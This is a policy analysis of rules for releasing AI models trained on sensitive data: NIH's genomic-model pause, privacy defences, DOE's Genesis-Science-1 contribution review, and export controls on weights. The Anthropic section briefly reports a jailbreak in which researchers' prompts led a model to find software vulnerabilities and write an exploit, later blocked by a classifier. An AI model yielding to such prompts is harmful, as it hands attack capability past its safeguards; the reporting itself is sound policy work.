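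The rule applies even if a laboratory shows that its model passed a memorisation test. This makes the rule easy to apply, because NIH does not have to judge evidence that experts still dispute. It also means that the ban is the same however much care a laboratory took over privacy.

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued on 30 May, described the ban as a pause and explained that generative models may memorise and leak their training data. NIH asked the public how serious the risk was and which techniques might reduce it, with comments due by 16 July 2025.

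Since then, NIH has worked on its data rules but has not set terms for releasing these models. In December 2025, it proposed a broader policy on human research data and changes to the 2014 genomic policy (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), issued in April, renewed the terms for people who build tools and infrastructure around the data. These developers may not pass on data derivatives without approval and must destroy them at the end of the project, but the terms don't mention generative AI. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the December proposal as under consideration in November 2026. The pause therefore appears to still be in force, about twenty months after it began.

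### Removing and disguising records

The simplest remedy is to leave sensitive records out of training. The billing team could drop every claim with a free-text note, or at least remove duplicates, which are the easiest records to memorise. This works only for records that somebody has recognised as sensitive, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from them. The loss is greatest for rare diseases, where a few very identifiable patients may provide most of the evidence. Records also have to be removed before training, because deleting one from the dataset afterwards doesn't remove its influence on the weights. Training again without the record is dependable but can be expensive. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a record are cheaper but harder to verify.

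De-identification removes the information that identifies a person from a record and keeps the rest. Under NIH's December proposal, neither repository staff nor later users should be able to readily work out who a research participant is. A laboratory must also meet one of two standards in the federal health privacy rule. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, or it can use Expert Determination, in which an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. Removing identifiers is relatively easy in tables but harder in free text, where a doctor's note about "the mayor's accident" identifies a patient without using a name.

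Even after a laboratory removes the name from a DNA sequence, somebody with another sample from the same person or a close relative may be able to identify them by matching the two. De-identification alone would therefore not be enough for open sharing under NIH's proposal. Genomic data would stay under controlled access unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and their institution judged the risk to be very low, or unless a federal law or international agreement required or authorised open sharing.

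### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular patient's record and the other doesn't. A training process M, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

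Adding or removing one patient's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the patient could lose, so a smaller value means stronger protection. When ε is zero, everyone's privacy is perfectly protected, but the model learns nothing from the data.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain patient was in the training set, and then studies the published model. If ε is 1, the attacker can become at most 73 per cent sure. If ε is 2, the limit is 88 per cent, and if ε is 10, it is above 99.99 per cent, which is hardly a guarantee. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore said very little. Most methods for training large models meet a slightly weaker version of the definition, which adds a very small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side.

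To train a model this way, developers cap how far each record can move the weights at each step and add random noise. The noise masks each record's influence but also makes the model perform worse, and reducing that loss takes more data and computing power. Google trained its open-weight model VaultGemma, released in September 2025, with an ε of at most 2. It found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token pieces of training text. In Google's comparison, however, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

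The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person may appear in many of them. If the billing team protects each claim with an ε of 1, a patient with ten claims has a combined ε of 10, which raises the attacker's maximum accuracy from 73 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The team should protect all of a patient's claims together, which requires more noise. Even that wouldn't fully protect genomes, since a model can learn something about a woman's DNA from her brother's.

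### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A team can write them by hand, or train a generator on real records and publish its output. Synthetic data are often the best choice for testing software. A claims file of invented patients can show that the billing program works, as long as the file is in the right format.

Training a model on synthetic records is riskier. The generator is itself a model, so it can memorise a real patient's record and reproduce it as a "synthetic" one. Making the generator differentially private reduces this risk but makes the synthetic records less accurate. Generators also tend to leave out rare cases, which may be what a medical researcher most wants to study, and somebody still has to compare the results with real data. Synthetic genomes made from NIH's controlled-access data might still be subject to the sharing rules.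 NIH's April terms give imputed datasets, in which software has filled in missing stretches of DNA, as an example of a data derivative, and a synthetic dataset seems at least as likely to count as one.

### Restricted access

NIH restricts both the data and the models to people it has approved. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with noise or deletion, but most of the burden falls on researchers outside the group, who can't build on the models. Once a model's makers destroy it at the end of a project, nobody can check the published results by running it. NIH also bars institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories.

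The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society, raised some of these drawbacks in its comments on the December proposal. AMIA (2026) urged NIH to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with few resources, and to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

An imputation server, which NIH already allows in limited circumstances, fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a large reference panel. On NIH's example server, outside users upload their data and get encrypted results back, but never receive the panel. The server deletes the data after seven days. In December, NIH asked whether it should let Approved Users run such servers themselves, provided that NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the servers and that they are protected against known attacks. If NIH agreed,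 a laboratory could offer a generative model in a similar way. Users could still attack the model through their queries, but the laboratory would keep control of it.

How well restricted access protects participants depends on the people and computers that handle the data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended that NIH actively monitor whether researchers follow the security rules for genomic data. The health department's inspector general found significant cybersecurity gaps in All of Us, an NIH research programme that holds sensitive genomic data, according to FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026). NIH agreed with the inspector general's recommendations, including one to add technical safeguards against downloading individual participants' data.

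## Genesis Open Models: reviewing outside contributions to a government-backed model

The Energy Department plans to train a large language model, Genesis-Science-1, partly on its laboratories' scientific material and then let anyone download the weights. NIH forbids this for models trained on its controlled genomic data. Genesis-Science-1 is the first model in a programme called Genesis Open Models. Universities, companies and laboratories can offer code, data and tests for the model, so the department has to review material that it didn't write and may know little about.

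The programme is part of the Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help.

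### Who builds the model and what they will publish

Arcee AI, an American start-up that trains open-weight models, announced Genesis-Science-1 with the department on 22 July 2026. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will secure the computing power, curate the data, and train, evaluate and release the model. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply reviewed material, choose realistic research tasks, design evaluations and judge the results.

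Arcee AI promised a model in the "trillion-parameter class" in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), meaning its weights will contain roughly a trillion numbers. Its earlier model, Trinity Large Thinking, has about 400 billion, and that project used around half the venture capital Arcee had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

Genesis-Science-1 will train in "workbenches", which are packages of code, data, tools, logs and partial results from which the model or a person could reconstruct a real piece of research. Scientists will then use the model through a system that runs approved tools in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and records each step. People will approve any decision that involves safety, security, publication or the use of resources. This rule seems to govern what the model does during a research project, and it is not clear whether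 it also covers the decision to publish the model itself.

Arcee planned to release the model before the end of 2026. Neither the company nor the department appears to have released it by late November, and FedScoop's review of the mission's first year doesn't mention it, though the article is mostly about funding. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists the release's contents as the weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration files, with no separate safety document. The technical report could include safety results, but the department hasn't promised any.

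The announcements don't name a licence either. Arcee released Trinity Large Thinking under Apache 2.0, which lets users redistribute the files. If Arcee chose a licence for Genesis-Science-1 that forbids redistribution, the weights might not qualify for the exclusion for published material in the Export Administration Regulations.

### An application without files

Suppose a team at a national laboratory wants to offer Genesis-Science-1 a thirty-year-old Fortran program and four thousand logs from supercomputer runs. The program simulates hot gas flowing past the blades of a power-station turbine. Several hundred of the logs are from runs that crashed. For some of the runs, a turbine manufacturer supplied the exact shape of its blades under a confidentiality agreement.

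This is close to what Arcee is looking for. The company says the most useful material is often messy, full of the partial runs, compiler errors and odd interfaces that polished benchmarks leave out. But it is also harder to clear than a tidy dataset. A log isn't written for publication, and it may contain account names, the location of every input file and many of the numbers the program read in.

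The programme has two tracks. Foundation-stage contributions are text, code and documentation, mostly for pretraining, when a model learns general patterns from a huge body of material. Post-training contributions include worked examples, complete workflows and tests, which developers later use to teach the model to carry out tasks. An organisation can apply to both tracks if it offers something different to each. For example, the team could submit the program and its manual to the first track and turn the logs into a workbench for the second. An organisation that wants to contribute a whole open-weight model can email the programme.

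The team's application describes the work and its importance, explains what material is ready, names the experts who can support it and proposes terms of use. The Department of Energy (2026) collects only descriptions and metadata at this stage, not the files themselves. Each contributor specifies how others may handle its material.

The department doesn't explain this arrangement, but it lets reviewers turn down an unsuitable offer without holding a copy of it. If the turbine program turned out to be export-controlled, showing its source code to a foreign-national reviewer could also count as a deemed export, while giving a general description of the program probably wouldn't.

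However, a description covers only what the applicants know about. If the team has forgotten that the manufacturer's blade shapes are in the logs, it won't mention them in the application, and the reviewers won't have the logs to check. Somebody still has to search the material itself, preferably before the team applies.

### The five gates

Each application has to pass five gates in order: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of the experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. The department's portal lists the gates but gives no criteria for them. Any description of what happens at each gate is therefore partly guesswork, based on what applicants have to provide and how Arcee plans to use it.

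The turbine team should meet the scientific fit criterion. The model's initial areas include energy systems, simulation campaigns and the modernisation of old supercomputer code. The department is also particularly interested in workflows that standard AI tests represent poorly, and restarting a crashed Fortran simulation is probably one of them.

Rights and handling is likely to be the hardest gate. The team has to show that it may share everything it offers, so it must either remove the manufacturer's blade shapes or get permission to include them. Arcee says that contributors keep ownership of their material and set the terms for its use, but some of those terms probably couldn't be upheld after an open release. If the manufacturer allowed "research use only", Arcee could respect that on its own computers, but a stranger who downloaded the weights would have signed no agreement with the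 manufacturer. The manufacturer also couldn't withdraw its permission after the release.

The team also needs to know whether Arcee will use its logs only for training or also put them in a public workbench. Logs used for training may or may not be recoverable from the weights, but anyone can open and search logs in a public workbench, so permission to train on them shouldn't automatically cover publishing them.

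For expert and evaluation readiness, the team probably has to name an engineer who can tell a sound simulation from one that merely finished running. It could also offer a held-out evaluation, a task that Arcee keeps out of training so the model can't memorise the answer. Diagnosing a crashed run would be a good task, since the team already knows the cause and can check the model's answer against it.

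Technical integration presumably means getting the old program to compile and run inside Arcee's sandbox. A contributor's files could also do damage at this point, because somebody has to run them. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for teams in the Genesis Mission, warns them to treat downloaded model weights as software that runs with the user's own permissions. It recommends checking that the files match the publisher's checksum or signature, and choosing formats that cannot execute code when loaded. The guide isn't written specifically for the people running the gates, but its advice suits them well if an outside organisation offers them a complete model.

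The department is in charge of the decision, with advice from academic, laboratory and industry partners. Arcee's July announcement listed the same gates but didn't identify who would be in charge. On its portal, the department hasn't named the officials who make the final selection or explained whether Arcee advises on material for its own model. It would be odd if Arcee had no say, because its engineers have to make the material work. But a company trying to finish a model within months may prefer a contribution that is ready now to one that still needs careful clearance, so it helps that the department makes the final decision.

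### Fourteen days

Arcee originally set the deadline for foundation-stage applications at 6 August, with delivery by 20 August. The department later moved these dates to 14 August and 28 August. Either way, contributors had 14 days between the application deadline and delivery. Post-training applications were due on 25 August and the material 20 days later, on 14 September. Excluding weekends and Labor Day, contributors had ten working days for the foundation stage and thirteen for post-training.

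The reviewers had to complete all five gates in the same period, unless they decided on early applications before the deadline. If they took a week to choose, the turbine team would have had five working days to hand over its program.

According to a press release from Arcee AI (2026), materials will enter the programme only after completing "the Department's release-review process". The Department of Energy (2026) did not repeat this promise in its announcement on 7 August. Arcee does not identify the process, but for laboratory material it probably means the checks required by DOE Order 471.7 plus the laboratory's own clearance, which at Livermore involves four reviewers. The promise appears in a passage about the department and its laboratories, so it is less clear whether the department would search files from a university or company or accept the contributor's word that they are clean.

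It is impossible to say whether a laboratory could clear the turbine material in a week, since Livermore, for one, gives no typical review time. Four thousand logs would be a lot to read in five days, although software could do some of the searching. Getting outside permissions may take even longer. In one of BIS's examples from Defense Department contracts, the sponsor has ninety days to review each release, more than six times the 14-day window.

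Clearing everything before applying is sensible, and the department may have expected it, since it asks applicants what material is "ready". But teams had little time to do this in the first round. A team that started work on the day of Arcee's announcement had 37 days until the foundation-stage delivery date, and one that first heard about the programme from the department's announcement had 21.

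The timetable therefore favoured material that its owners had already made public. Such material is the safest to contribute but adds the least, because Arcee could have downloaded much of it without the programme. Later rounds should be easier, because the department expects new deadlines about every three months and a team can begin its clearance well before it applies.

### Outputs that need the same review as their inputs

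In its guide for Genesis Mission teams, the department warns that "outputs can be restricted too". Code, analyses or summaries may need the same handling and review as the inputs if they were generated from controlled inputs or if they describe methods that are export-controlled or dual-use (having both civilian and military applications). Teams should follow their own institution's review process before they publish or share such outputs.

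Suppose the turbine team has permission to use an AI assistant on the manufacturer's data and asks it to summarise how blade shape affects temperature. The summary may reveal the confidential shapes even if it doesn't reproduce any of the original files. Now suppose the assistant combines only published papers into a detailed method for cooling the blades of a military jet engine. The method may still need an export review because of what it describes, even though none of its sources were controlled.

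The department says only that outputs "may" need the same review, and that its guide doesn't replace an institution's existing rules. The guide lists code, analyses and summaries but not model weights, so applying it to Genesis-Science-1 is an inference, though a reasonable one. Because models can memorise training data, weights trained on controlled logs carry some of the same risk as the logs. NIH already explicitly counts the parameters of a model trained on its genomic data as a derivative of that data.

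If Arcee keeps its promise, the first situation shouldn't arise, because every log will have passed release review before training begins. The second could still arise, because reviewers approve files one at a time, or at best one collection at a time, whereas the model learns from all of them together. A log from one laboratory might describe how a material melts, and a program from another might calculate stresses in a rotating part, with nothing sensitive in either. A model trained on both, along with a large share of the published literature, might be able to explain something that neither laboratory would have agreed to publish. Checking the inputs again wouldn't reveal this, so reviewers would have to test the finished model's answers.

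The same guidance matters for anyone who adapts the model later. The department hopes that teams will fine-tune Genesis-Science-1 for their own fields. The turbine team, for example, could download the public weights and fine-tune them on the manufacturer's confidential shapes. The original model would still be public, but the team should treat its adapted version as restricted until somebody has reviewed it.

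### What ModCon has published

The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) would be the most likely place to find common rules for releasing models, if the department's laboratories had any. Zhang (2025) reported that the department awarded Argonne National Laboratory $30 million for the consortium, which aims to build self-improving models for science and engineering. Argonne also hosts the portal for Genesis Open Models, although the public documents don't identify ModCon as running that programme.

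The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a set of slides from May, describes an organisation with many of the teams needed for a release review. One team works on AI security and safety, and another on evaluation. A data team is developing standards and policies for using data, and secure ways to share and publish it. A fourth team negotiates agreements with outside partners and protects intellectual property. The slides contain no rule for deciding whether a model may be released outside the laboratories.

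The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, comes somewhat closer. The department plans to catalogue every model in a secure repository with a model card, a short document that usually describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. It will also create open tests of each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. But the fact sheet gives no passing score and doesn't define "safety". For a model that advises on experiments, safety might mean only that it doesn't recommend procedures that would damage equipment.

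In October 2026 the department published Genesis Agent Skills, its first package of resources from ModCon and a related cloud-computing project. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026), the package helps AI coding tools answer questions about AI safety, data governance and scientific workflows. For example, a researcher can ask a coding assistant for a safety evaluation of a program. This could help the turbine team find problems in its code, but a clean result would only be guidance and wouldn't authorise a release. The department's guide for Genesis teams also says that security tools in general do not replace data approval or human judgment.

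ModCon may well have unpublished release rules, perhaps in agreements with its partners. An outside contributor can't rely on rules it hasn't seen, so it would do better to ask for them before delivering anything.

### Who tests for dangerous abilities

The gates and the release-review promise apply to what goes into Genesis-Science-1. They do much less to address what a stranger could do with the finished model, which release review also has to consider. Arcee and the department describe evaluations in which scientists judge whether the model can take a project from plan to report, recover from tool failures and leave enough evidence for others to reproduce the result. A model could do very well on all of these evaluations and also be good at helping someone make a chemical weapon.

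The public documents describe no test for that. They don't list any dangerous abilities that would delay the release, or address the possibility that a hostile user could train the published model further. Arcee is responsible for evaluation and release, but it isn't clear whether the department could stop a release if it disliked the results. Under the department's guide, Genesis teams should name the person responsible for approving any consequential action. Publishing a trillion-parameter model surely qualifies, but neither Arcee nor the department has publicly named that person.

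The risk may be small. According to The Decoder, Trinity Large Thinking did well on tests of AI agents but scored clearly below Claude Opus 4.6 on general reasoning. A new model that is less capable than the best public models might add little to what people can already do. But Arcee is building this one on a newer generation of Trinity models and training it to do long scientific projects with expert help from the national laboratories, so the earlier scores are weak evidence about it. The White House review of frontier models may not provide better evidence, since it has an exemption for open weights.

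The department is unusually well placed to do the testing itself because the Genesis models team draws on all 17 of its national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories. Staff at the weapons laboratories can recognise dangerous nuclear information that a start-up's engineers would probably miss. The department may already be planning such tests without having announced them.

### Open by default, or export-controlled?

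Before the programme began, the department received conflicting advice on how open its AI work should be. It had asked for ideas on training scientists and engineers to use AI, with replies due by 4 March 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026). Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public website for sharing AI models, urged the department to make open datasets, models, tests and documentation the default output of every programme it supports. Hugging Face would allow exceptions based on risk, with delayed or conditional release for security or intellectual property reasons.

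Hugging Face argued that laboratories and universities waste public money when they rebuild resources that others have made but not shared. It cited the Materials Project, a public database with more than 600,000 users. In its own analysis of over 850,000 models, the share disclosing their training data fell from nearly 80 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Hugging Face blamed the incentives that researchers face and proposed making publication a condition of funding. It has a commercial interest in this, since more open models mean more use of its website, but that interest doesn't determine whether its argument about duplicated work is sound.

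The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wanted much tighter control. It was responding to a different request, the Department of Energy's *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), which asked how to organise partnerships that would prepare laboratory data for AI. The foundation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed export-controlled access to models trained on the department's data and mandatory screening of foreign nationals who use the partnership's resources. Under the proposal, close allies could share computing power after deployment in the United States.

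The foundation said the models should be controlled to preserve American companies' competitive advantage, and did not argue that they would be dangerous. Its proposal would therefore restrict a harmless model of battery materials because it was trained on public data that foreign competitors would like to have, but would presumably let an American customer get a model that was good at designing toxins. Hugging Face's exceptions could in principle distinguish between the two, but it didn't define the tiers of risk or say who would assign models to them, so it is unclear what "open by default" would mean in a difficult case.

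Both submissions appeal to American competitiveness, as does Arcee, which argues that institutions handling sensitive work need an American alternative to the strong open models from China. The two submissions disagree about where the advantage comes from. Open release makes sense if the advantage comes mainly from having researchers everywhere build on American models, but if it comes from data that nobody else has, publishing a model trained on that data gives some of the advantage away. Neither Hugging Face nor the foundation offered evidence that would settle this, and the answer could easily differ between fields.

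The department's practical case for open weights is that its laboratories need to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it and run it without depending on an outside company. Structured access for the laboratories and approved universities would meet that need without a full release. The stronger case for full release is that it would help science in general, because researchers outside the approved group could check a published result by running the same model. Export-controlled access would make that harder even inside the United States, where a university might need a licence before a foreign student could work with the model.

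So far the department has mostly chosen openness, though its release plans for Genesis-Science-1 don't include the training data, which Hugging Face wanted published. Switching to the foundation's approach later would be difficult. Once Arcee posts unclassified weights that anyone may pass on, the published exclusion should remove them from the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, and no later policy could recall the copies.

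## Export controls on model weights, from the 2025 rule to the 2026 Anthropic order

American officials have twice applied export law to AI models themselves, through a general rule in January 2025 and a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Neither stopped anyone from publishing weights, because the rule exempted open-weight models and Anthropic does not publish its weights. But a developer about to publish a model could receive a similar letter, and export law's exclusion for published material might not help it in time.

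### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The new entry on the Commerce Control List was 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights as know-how rather than software, which is marked with a D.

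The control applied to the weights of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes this threshold as a proxy for what a model can do. Developers could not export such weights to countries in the lowest of the rule's three tiers. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and their data centres had to meet strict security standards.

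The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the threshold. Guarding a model achieves little if a foreign laboratory can download a better one for free. The second exemption also meant the rule would cover fewer closed models each time somebody published a stronger open one.

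BIS exempted open weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The best open models were behind the best closed ones, so the exemption gave away relatively little. It also matched the exclusion for published material. BIS could have written an exception to that exclusion, as it has for encryption software and gun files, but chose not to. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, correctly says that this left most open-source AI development outside export control, but BIS intended that result.

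The exemption did little for a model awaiting publication, because its weights were not yet widely available. A developer that planned to publish a very large model the following month would apparently have needed a licence to send the weights to some foreign partners before then.

### How much training 10^26 operations is

Developers usually estimate the operations needed for training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. These examples use invented but realistic sizes:

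| Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token crosses the threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. But many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens reaches 6 per cent of the threshold, and crossing it would take about 333 trillion. So we can't determine whether Genesis-Science-1 would cross the threshold from Arcee's description of it as "trillion-parameter class".

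The formula also doesn't account for what the model learned. A small model trained only to find and exploit software bugs could fall far below 10^26 and be more dangerous than a general chatbot above that threshold.

### What is left of the rule

According to BIS, companies had 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and said a replacement would follow.

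Accounts of the rule's status differ, and a press release does not remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. Harvard Law Review's June 2026 essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that BIS rescinded the rule. That month, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration "is not enforcing" the Biden-era controls on models, which suggests that the rule still existed.

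It is safest to assume that 4E091 is dormant. A company that wants to export very large closed weights should check whether the entry is still in the current control list, since a promise not to enforce a rule may not bind the next administration. The entry's status makes no difference to open-weight developers, because the rule exempted them.

For a while the administration's policy also seemed friendly to open-weight models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, suggested that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He contrasted this with the year before, when "policymakers in DC were debating a ban". But BIS kept its older powers to require a licence for particular users and uses, and it used one of those powers ten months later.

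### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners to help them defend software against attack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday.

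The Commerce Department never published the order in the Federal Register, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out. The public knows the text of this document, the government's most important in the case, through Bloomberg, which published it on 16 June. A US official had already confirmed that the department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

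The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company about a new licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. The order covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent US residents. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

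Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses and users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the use of section 744.22 odd. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries doesn't obviously justify cutting off civilians in countries such as Norway.

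The letter also said little about what the models could do. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said the company had received no specific details of the concern and only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

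The fuller explanation comes from press reports and from Anthropic, which had an interest in how people understood the episode. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Another report suggested that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

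Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the company's much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic hasn't shown that the same is true of everything Fable could do with its safeguards off, and the company itself says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

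### How the order ended

The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to a list of "trusted partners", to those partners' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of Mythos or Fable, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). The requirement had lasted 18 days, and Fable became available again on 1 July.

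In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

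Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations even after the second letter, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" on widening access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After June, a request may be enough to make a company limit access, since every company now knows that refusing could lead to an order.

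The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers and raised questions for the wider AI industry. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The lack of interagency review may be a weak point. Section 4817 lists informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control, but these controls are for technology identified through an interagency process under the same section.

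### Whether using a model exports it

The order's greatest legal difficulty was that Anthropic hadn't sent its model anywhere. When a user in Paris types a question, a computer runs the model and sends back an answer, but the user never receives the weights.

The deemed export rule applies if the company has "released" technology to a foreign person, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it hasn't. In 2016, BIS interpreted the rule to mean that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule also excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

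Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But one person's question about a recipe reveals almost nothing about the weights, and the order applied from each person's first question. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised another theory, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build a controlled item. That theory would fit an answer explaining how to make a missile part, but Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole.

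A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which may make it harder to get a court to decide the question.

### A letter that arrives before publication

Suppose an American start-up plans to post the weights of a new model on Friday, and an "is informed" letter arrives on Thursday.

The government would have a stronger legal case than it had with Anthropic. The weights are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreigner probably is a release. They are also still unpublished, so the regulations apply to them. A letter worded like the one Anthropic received would also immediately stop the start-up's foreign engineers from working with the weights.

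The start-up's lawyers would cite the exclusion for published material, which has no exception for model weights. A letter can add a licence requirement to items covered by the regulations, but it's hard to see how it could change the definition of "published". The government would reply that the upload is an export, and that the weights were still controlled when it began.

On the text alone, the start-up seems to have the better argument, but I don't expect many companies to test it. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to twenty years in prison, and the Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic thought the order against it was a mistake but complied within hours. So the government can probably stop a release for at least a few weeks by notifying one company.

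A government letter comes too late once the weights are public, because the published exclusion should cover the copies even if the government tries to punish the company for posting them. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic also had a "plausible out" under this exclusion, but that seems generous, since Anthropic had given the public access to Fable without publishing its weights.

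This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to post everything at once, because they are then exposed to a letter only until the upload finishes. Sharing weights with a few vetted researchers first, and watching for problems, leaves a company exposed for that whole period.

### Bernstein and Junger

The start-up could also argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish. The best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government regulated encryption software as a weapon.

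Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Such a restraint is lawful only with firm time limits and prompt court review, and the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The judges stressed that their holding was narrow and did not treat all software as speech.

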